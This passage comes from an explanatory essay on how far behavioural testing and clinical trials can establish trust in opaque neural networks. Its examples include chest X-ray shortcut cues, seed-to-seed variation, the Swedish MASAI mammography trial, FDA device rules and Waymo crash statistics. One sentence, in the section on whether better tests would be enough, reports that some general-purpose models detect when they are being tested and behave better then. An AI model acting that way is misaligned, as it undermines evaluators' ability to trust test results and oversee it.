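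The Indiana result is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because it depends on only 39 cases of pneumonia. Hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment, so the comparison can't establish the cause by itself. But Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals and on patients in Indiana. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, the network's score on the first two hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that networks can exploit the difference between hospitals.

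Researchers can train a network to ignore a cue once they have identified it. Hospital staff often X-ray very ill patients from the front, in bed, and other patients from behind, standing, so the direction of the X-ray can hint at pneumonia. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a training method that made a network's answer independent of this direction. The network did better at outside hospitals than one with ordinary training. The researchers had to suspect the direction of the X-ray beforehand, so the method wouldn't have removed a cue that nobody had identified.

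### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks trained in the same way on the same data don't all have the same fault, so a misleading cue in the data can't be the whole problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere.

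Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the same ImageNet pictures with the same program. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The researchers also made 30 copies of a larger network called BiT, which had first learned from a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested all the copies on kinds of pictures the networks had not been trained on. Four of these tests used strongly distorted pictures, and a fifth, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

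| Test pictures | 50 copies of ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | 30 copies of BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

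The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. If those scores roughly followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would have been about ten points apart. Copies with similar scores also made different mistakes. Two copies gave different answers for about 25% of the ordinary pictures in the categories that ObjectNet covers, and for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

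The table also shows that all the copies did much worse on most of the altered pictures, which is a bigger problem than the variation between seeds. The larger network greatly reduced this problem, with five times the accuracy of ResNet-50 on motion blur. It did less to make the results predictable, because its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures but more on altered contrast. The larger network's copies also shared the same first stage of training, so completely separate copies might have varied more. Developers have built far larger networks since 2020, and these figures do not show how much those vary.

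A developer who trained 50 copies of a network could not simply keep the one that did best on ordinary pictures, because the copies that did best on those were not reliably the best on distorted ones. Success with one kind of distortion did not reliably predict success with another, so the developer would have to test for each condition separately. Choosing the copy that does best on pixelated pictures would barely reduce accuracy on ordinary ones, though, because all the copies have nearly the same ordinary accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that better behaviour under new conditions need not reduce a network's standard score.

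They found the same effect in a network intended for clinics, which detects signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They made ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera's sample had only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that this was unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the copies predicted the probability of disease about equally accurately on each of the four familiar cameras, but their accuracy clearly differed on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall, but for most of those types chance could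 explain the extra variation.

This weakens the case for trusting a new version of a network because the previous one proved reliable. If a car company retrains its pedestrian detector from scratch, with the same pictures and the same program, the new version may match the old one on the standard test but still detect pedestrians less reliably in snow.

### Whether better tests would be enough

A defender of testing can point out that people found all of these faults by watching what a network did. The vehicle swerved at the bridge, the X-ray scores fell in Indiana, and the copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about pixelated pictures. Testers who know about these faults can add bridges, outside hospitals and pixelation to their tests, much as steel buyers could add cold and notches to theirs. Developers can also use the results to improve the next network, as Pomerleau did.

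That argument is mostly right, though some of the experimenters also looked inside the networks. Szegedy and colleagues used the weights to work out which pixels to change. Later researchers found attacks that need only the outputs. According to Scientific American, Pomerleau discovered his network's reliance on grass only after extensively testing its responses to different pictures. But his thesis also displays the weights as an image, with large ones at the upper corners. This was practical because the network had only four units between the picture and the steering output.

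In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described an earlier fault that is a clearer example. A network that had learned to drive on a dirt road with a ditch on the right drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. He understood why only after analysing the network's internal units. The network had been steering by the ditch, which was now on the left. Researchers have since tried to find such faults in much larger networks by examining their internal workings.

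The critic mainly objects that testers can't test for a condition they haven't thought of. Pomerleau prepared his network for missing grass and passing cars, but not for the change in road width that came later. Cummings describes computer vision systems in cars that made errors when snow partly covered lane markings or a branch partly hid a traffic sign. Engineers usually respond by collecting more pictures of whatever went wrong. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and asks how much of it is practical, since every new sensor, and every new condition it is used in, may require a large amount of new data.

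However, testers don't always need to think of the condition that causes a fault. Testing the network on X-rays from Indiana, where doctors might use it, was enough to reveal the fall in its score, and nobody had to suspect the hospital labels first. A test on a random sample from real use can reveal faults that nobody imagined, if the conditions that trigger them are common enough to appear in the sample. If a condition occurs in one encounter out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of including it even once, and many more to measure how often the network fails in it. The critic's objection is therefore strongest for rare conditions and for places where the developers have not yet collected data.

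A company can also use behavioural tests to decide that a network isn't ready to deploy, without first explaining the failures in terms of the network's weights. But some general-purpose models can detect when they are being tested, and if they behave better during tests, good results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

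## Clinical trials and unexplained treatments in medicine

Doctors learned long ago that laboratory results can be a poor guide to what will happen in patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach the market, and half of those that get to the last stage of trials fail there. Doctors therefore judge a treatment mainly by giving it to people and measuring the results, often without knowing how it works. Several philosophers and doctors have used this precedent to defend opaque networks, and have developed the argument more carefully than anyone has developed the one from steel.

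### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and researchers still disagree about how it does so. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and nobody can fully explain how they cause unconsciousness.

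Doctors began using aspirin and ether, without knowing how they worked, decades before randomised trials became common. Nobody needed a trial to see that ether stopped patients screaming during surgery. Trials played a larger part in the acceptance of lithium, which Danish psychiatrists tested in a partly randomised trial in the early 1950s. The benefit of a neural network is rarely as obvious as ether's. Only a trial can show whether new software has raised the number of cancers found from five in every thousand women to six, because a radiologist can't tell that from a month's work.

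Some of these drugs also did harm that nobody foresaw. Thalidomide, which went on sale as a sedative in 1957, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies before its makers withdrew it. In the 1980s health authorities warned parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox, because it could bring on Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver. Neither more than 80 years of use nor Vane's explanation of how aspirin works had revealed the danger. Researchers found it by comparing children who developed the syndrome with similar children who did not.

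### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not hold neural networks to a standard it doesn't meet itself. London wrote that people expect experts to explain their decisions because experts in fields such as structural engineering can. Medical knowledge of causes is much less complete, and counting results has often been more reliable than trusting a confident explanation. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers also expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often.

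London concluded that carefully testing a system's accuracy against the alternatives matters most. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate tests lead to more deaths.

His examples show that a plausible theory is no substitute for a trial, but a case he discusses himself suggests that looking inside a model can still be useful. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die gave people with asthma a lower risk than others. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The prediction was right for patients who got that treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care. A trial might have exposed the problem through the deaths of such patients, but Rich Caruana and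 his colleagues found it without harming anyone, by reading a simpler model trained on the same data.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque systems on different grounds. They argue that software that claims to explain a network is itself a program that a doctor needs a reason to trust. A coloured map of the "important" parts of a scan may only make the doctor feel that she understands. They would rather base trust on a good record, as computational reliabilism does, but they hold that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. Even if a network is right that an 88-year-old has a tumour, that does not settle whether she should have surgery. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

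### The Swedish mammography trial

The best trial evidence for deep learning comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. For the MASAI trial, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one supported by Transpara. This commercial system scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marks suspicious spots. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

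Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the later counts of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
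| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers per thousand women (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), did 44% fewer readings and caused hardly any more false alarms. Getting this strong result did not require anyone to explain the network. Because women were randomly assigned to the groups, the groups were probably alike in age, health and everything else that matters, including things nobody recorded. A difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from how the mammograms were read.

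The effect on interval cancers is less clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, though news reports spoke of a 12% reduction. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly.

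Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with the software, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. That left 420 known cancers in one group and 355 in the other, although two randomly assigned groups should have had about the same number. Some of the extra cancers probably have counterparts in the other group that will be found at the next screening, in which case the software helped radiologists find cancer earlier, as screening is meant to do. Others might never have caused any trouble. Hernström and colleagues found that many of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and that about half of the extra non-invasive ones were high-grade, so they can't simply be dismissed as harmless. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis. Kristina Lång, who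 led the trial, explains in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use interval cancers as a stand-in for deaths because deaths take so long to count.

### Other scanners, later versions and small groups

A trial measures an average effect in the people who took part. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), notes that the MASAI trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and that it did not record ethnicity.

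The type of scanner can considerably affect how many women an AI system recalls after breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms. It would have recalled 6.3% of women scanned with one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% of those scanned with its newer one. They then ran the system in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care. They had chosen its threshold using images from 2016, and at the two services that ran these sites it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they reset the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

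The system still ranked scans by risk as well as before, so the threshold was the main problem, and simple monitoring exposed it. A drop in the number of cancers found would be much harder to spot, because the whole London study included only 73 cancers detected at screening and the weekly numbers varied a lot.

New versions raise the same difficulty. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but clinics could use version 2.1 from December 2024, more than a year before the final results came out. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran both versions on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but 11 of the 737 lost their top score. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist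 would have read those 11 scans instead of two. Among interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it.

An average result can hide failures in small groups of patients. If one woman in a thousand has some unusual feature that the network handles badly, MASAI's AI group contained about 53 such women, and most likely none of them had cancer, so the trial could not have shown whether the software misses cancers in such women. Kelly and colleagues had the same problem with much larger groups. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the system seemed slightly less sensitive than the first reader, but so few had cancer that the result is weak evidence.

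A system that improves results on average can still make them worse for some patients. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with their system, the new arrangement caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had caught. Most patients would accept that exchange.

### Trials with smaller gains, or none

Other studies of breast screening are less favourable than MASAI. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies with about a million screens and found practically no change in cancer detection (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Many such studies use old mammograms, which may understate the benefit because nobody called back the women whom only the software would have flagged. The studies also used AI in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial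 Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Swedish trial in which software replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by about 4%, and a Korean study in which it helped a single radiologist and detection rose by about 14%. The review pools these two studies with MASAI but advises against using the pooled figure, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

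England has begun a much larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy helped doctors find more of them. In one, the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

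Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, some with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI chatbot model that is now several generations old. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. An accurate model may therefore do almost nothing to improve the diagnoses of doctors who use it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but didn't test these explanations.

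Doctors can also trust software too much. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists invented mammogram ratings and told them the ratings came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products, so these figures are a poor guide to routine work. In a later randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a chatbot gave them faulty advice.

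Unlike a test of the network alone, a trial of the whole procedure includes these human reactions. MASAI's result therefore applies to Swedish radiologists working with Transpara, and a hospital whose staff rely more heavily on Transpara might do worse.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the choice that London offers between accuracy and explanation. In a 2019 paper she argued that for high-stakes decisions developers should from the start build models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points system that a doctor can add up on paper. Boris Babic and colleagues distinguish interpretable models from "explainable" ones, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. An interpretable model makes its decisions with a function people can follow, while an "explainable" model keeps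 its opaque function and adds a simpler one that imitates it.

Rudin thinks the second arrangement is dangerous. If the imitation always agreed with the network, nobody would need the network. If it agrees 90% of the time, it misrepresents the network for the other 10% of patients, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. For tables of meaningful facts, such as age, blood pressure and previous illnesses, she reports that simple and complicated methods often do about equally well once developers have prepared the data carefully. The pneumonia case supports her, because Caruana's team later built a readable model that predicted deaths about as well as the opaque methods they compared it with.

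Readable networks are harder to build for images, since no single pixel means anything by itself. Rudin's group has tried to build some, including one for mammograms called AsymMirai. The group had noticed that Mirai, an opaque network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer, seemed to depend largely on differences between her left and right breasts. AsymMirai makes that comparison explicitly and shows where the difference lies. In a study published in 2024, AsymMirai's AUC, the ranking score that Zech and colleagues used for X-rays, was 0.79 for cancer within a year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. Over five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71.

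AsymMirai kept most of Mirai's accuracy, but not all of it. It is only partly readable, because it still uses layers of a deep network to turn each breast into the numbers it compares. Rudin could answer that doctors who see where the breasts differ will catch some of the model's mistakes, and that this may matter more than the 0.05 loss in AUC. That is possible, but it would take a trial to find out. For now, her position is strong for tables of patient data but unproven for scans.

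### Explanations after the fact

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agree with Rudin that current explanations of opaque networks mislead people, but they draw a different conclusion. They wrote in 2021 that a heat map on a chest X-ray can show which part of a lung a network responded to, but not whether it responded to the cloudiness of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a texture no doctor would notice. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues therefore advised against relying on such explanations for individual patients and recommended thorough validation in many settings instead.

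Sánchez adds that different explanation methods can contradict each other about the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may raise doctors' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and software and help doctors justify their decisions.

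A British study partly supports that reply. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes how 22 readers settled disagreements between a human reader and an AI system, using mammograms from 50,000 women whose later health was known. They rightly overruled many of the system's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women who were later found to have cancer. A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan has little reason to accept an AI finding that comes without an explanation, and the study suggests that better explanations could lead to earlier detection.

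The history of a widely used sepsis alarm supports the position of Ghassemi and her colleagues. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. The model was a form of logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that people can normally read, rather than a deep network. Its maker had kept the details private, so Rudin could fairly say that nobody had been able to read it. Still, an outside test exposed the problem, and such a test works just as well on a deep network.

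*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews both sides of the debate and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This distinction seems sensible, although a well-tested autonomous system could still be safer than having no specialist at all.

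### How far a network resembles a drug

Chemists know what a drug is made of even when no one knows how it works. They can check that every tablet contains the same molecule, and they can often guess at its side effects from those of related molecules. Doctors can start with a small dose and raise it. Lithium's helpful dose is close to its poisonous one, so doctors made it usable by measuring its level in patients' blood. A network's threshold can be adjusted somewhat like a dose, and resetting it helped in London. But, as with the pedestrian detector, lowering the threshold does not catch cases that the network scores near zero.

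Drugs also work more reliably in new settings than networks do. People differ in their genes and diets, and some drugs fail in some people, but a network may stop working just because a hospital buys a new scanner. The chest X-ray experiment showed how a network's score can depend on which hospital took the image.

After thalidomide, governments set up systems through which doctors report suspected side effects. These work best when the harm looks unusual, but a cancer that software missed looks like any other missed cancer and may go unnoticed for years. To detect such errors, someone has to collect and compare the results of thousands of patients, as the researchers did with the sepsis model.

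In one respect, networks are easier to test than drugs, because a new version of a network can be tested on data from past patients and a new drug cannot. Larsen and colleagues tested a new version on a decade of old mammograms without risk to anyone.

### What American regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most diagnostic AI systems as medical devices, under looser rules than for drugs. Drug makers normally have to show in clinical trials that a new drug works. For most AI devices, the maker instead uses a route called 510(k), which requires showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Tests on stored images are often enough, and the FDA doesn't require an account of how the network reaches its outputs. This is reasonable for software that only sharpens a scan or measures a heart chamber, but less reassuring for software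 that helps decide who has cancer.

A device maker must usually apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it instead to get the FDA's agreement in advance to a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. The maker could then retrain its network on images from a new scanner and release the result if it passed the agreed tests. A broader redesign that the plan doesn't describe needs a new application.

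Few AI devices have reached the market on evidence like MASAI's. Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by the end of 2020, and found that 126 had been evaluated only in retrospective studies. A 2025 review of 903 devices found reports of clinical performance studies for a little over half. Only about 8% of those studies were prospective and 2% were randomised. Public summaries are incomplete, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. One exception is a system the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Its maker had first tested it prospectively on 900 people with diabetes, and it detected the disease in 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't.

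## The road record of driverless cars

Researchers assess the safety of driverless cars by counting their crashes and estimating how many human drivers would have had on the same streets. Nobody has assigned journeys at random to a machine or a person, as Swedish researchers did with mammograms when testing software that reads them. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has by far the largest record, and has carried the public without anyone in the driver's seat since 2020. Its cars use neural networks to interpret data from their cameras, lasers and radars. They also use detailed maps, and can request guidance from remote staff in confusing situations. The crash figures therefore reflect the performance of the whole system, and are weak evidence of how reliable any one network in it is.

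### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The mileages that Waymo publishes for its five main areas add up to 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, the company counts 94.82% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. The two underlying numbers follow from these. If human drivers would have had E such crashes and Waymo had k, then

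E − k = 55 and k/E = 1 − 0.9482,

which gives an E of about 58 and a k of 3. The city figures imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

With only three serious crashes, the count could be low by luck. If crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 0.62 would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers gives a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes. This treats the 58 as exact, which it isn't. But even if Waymo's human figure were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be 90%, with an interval from 70% to 98%.

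Less serious crashes are more common, so chance affects their totals less. The first three rows below come from the company's percentages, and the others from its counts by type of crash.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
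| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, which helps explain the last row. A car can't do much about the driver behind it.

### Estimating what human drivers would have done

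Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars involves two human-driven vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car involves only one Waymo. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead of vehicles for human drivers would make them look almost twice as safe as they are.

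Location makes a bigger difference. When the company weights the human figures by how much its cars drive in each part of a city, human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. If a fleet were compared with a single national average, it could seem much safer just by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix.

People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so it raises its estimate of the human rate by nearly half. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The company doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in those comparisons.

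The comparison cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are yearly averages. It also cannot separate sober, attentive drivers from the rest, because nobody records how far they drive. The benchmark is therefore the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, and a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend would want a different comparison. The age of the cars seems to matter less. In a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

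Waymo compares its car's ability to avoid collisions with that of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't easily turn this comparison into a crash rate. It made such a comparison after a crash in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports the company's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that in its model an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. This is a good argument about braking, but a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 past a school at drop-off time. Federal investigators are asking how the car should behave in such places.

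The method comes from journal papers. The largest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. They also found fewer injuries in single-vehicle crashes. The newer figures show the same pattern over almost five times the distance. Peer reviewers can judge whether the method is sound, but they don't check the company's mileage records.

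### What outsiders make of the company's data

Some of the data depends less on Waymo's goodwill than critics suggest. Federal rules require every operator to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, but it would have to have overstated that mileage more than fivefold for the exaggeration alone to produce its 82% reduction in injury crashes.

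The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, checked the comparison by another method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read operators' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

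The judgement is subjective, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. Police involvement is a rough check on it. The crash reports mention police in 16% of the cases that the three researchers judged too minor to report, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clear ones. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting every crash that involved the police would give about 82 crashes instead of 64, and a rate still 60% below the human one. The exact percentage depends on who decides which crashes count.

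The comparison depends even more on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's estimate and 1.27 by the IIHS estimate (Teoh and colleagues). Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives most weight to the streets its cars use, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. The IIHS study also uses a stricter test for which Waymo crashes count, so it still finds a 76% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 90%. Combining one study's human figure with the other's Waymo figure would distort the comparison.

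Another difficulty is that many of Waymo's cars are empty, so they have no passengers to injure. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved such a car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from several operators with human-driven crashes that American police recorded between 2021 and 2024. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash causes injury, not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes are down by 82% too.

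Jang also shows why the operators' own descriptions are a weak source. In 46% of the crashes where the official form named a police agency, the written account did not mention the police, so the language model Jang used to sort the accounts classified the crash as too minor to report. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the operators' accounts.

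Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted in Waymo's previous update (2026), says that the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions. Hughes (2026) is less convinced in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. David Harkey, the IIHS president, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the federal data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. His concern seems right, because although the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile is strong, much of it depends on a figure that the company chose to publish.

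### Why deaths are still too few to compare

Teoh and colleagues used records of human driving in which 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the death rate that RAND used, partly because it includes every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, about six human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

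A record with no fatal crashes would then be good evidence, because a fleet with six expected would have none only 0.25% of the time. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The crash still counts, because the comparison ignores fault. With one fatal crash, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.03 to 5.6, just below six. With two, it runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which includes six, so a single crash could change the conclusion.

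The estimate of six fatal crashes is also rough, because about a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS comparison happened on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour, and none of Waymo's did. If people driving on Waymo's streets would have had only three or four fatal crashes, Waymo's one would not be low enough to show a difference. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and includes them with serious injuries. Its total mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths.

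### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's cars have kept making mistakes that hardly affect the averages, because most hurt nobody. In American law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo usually fixes by sending its cars new software. In spring 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive into flooded roads. One had done so in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused service in Texas and Georgia in May.

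Freeways have been a bigger problem. Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and the company stopped the rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall notice, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first fault is a bad choice made after the car has detected the cones, while the second is a failure to interpret what the cones mean.

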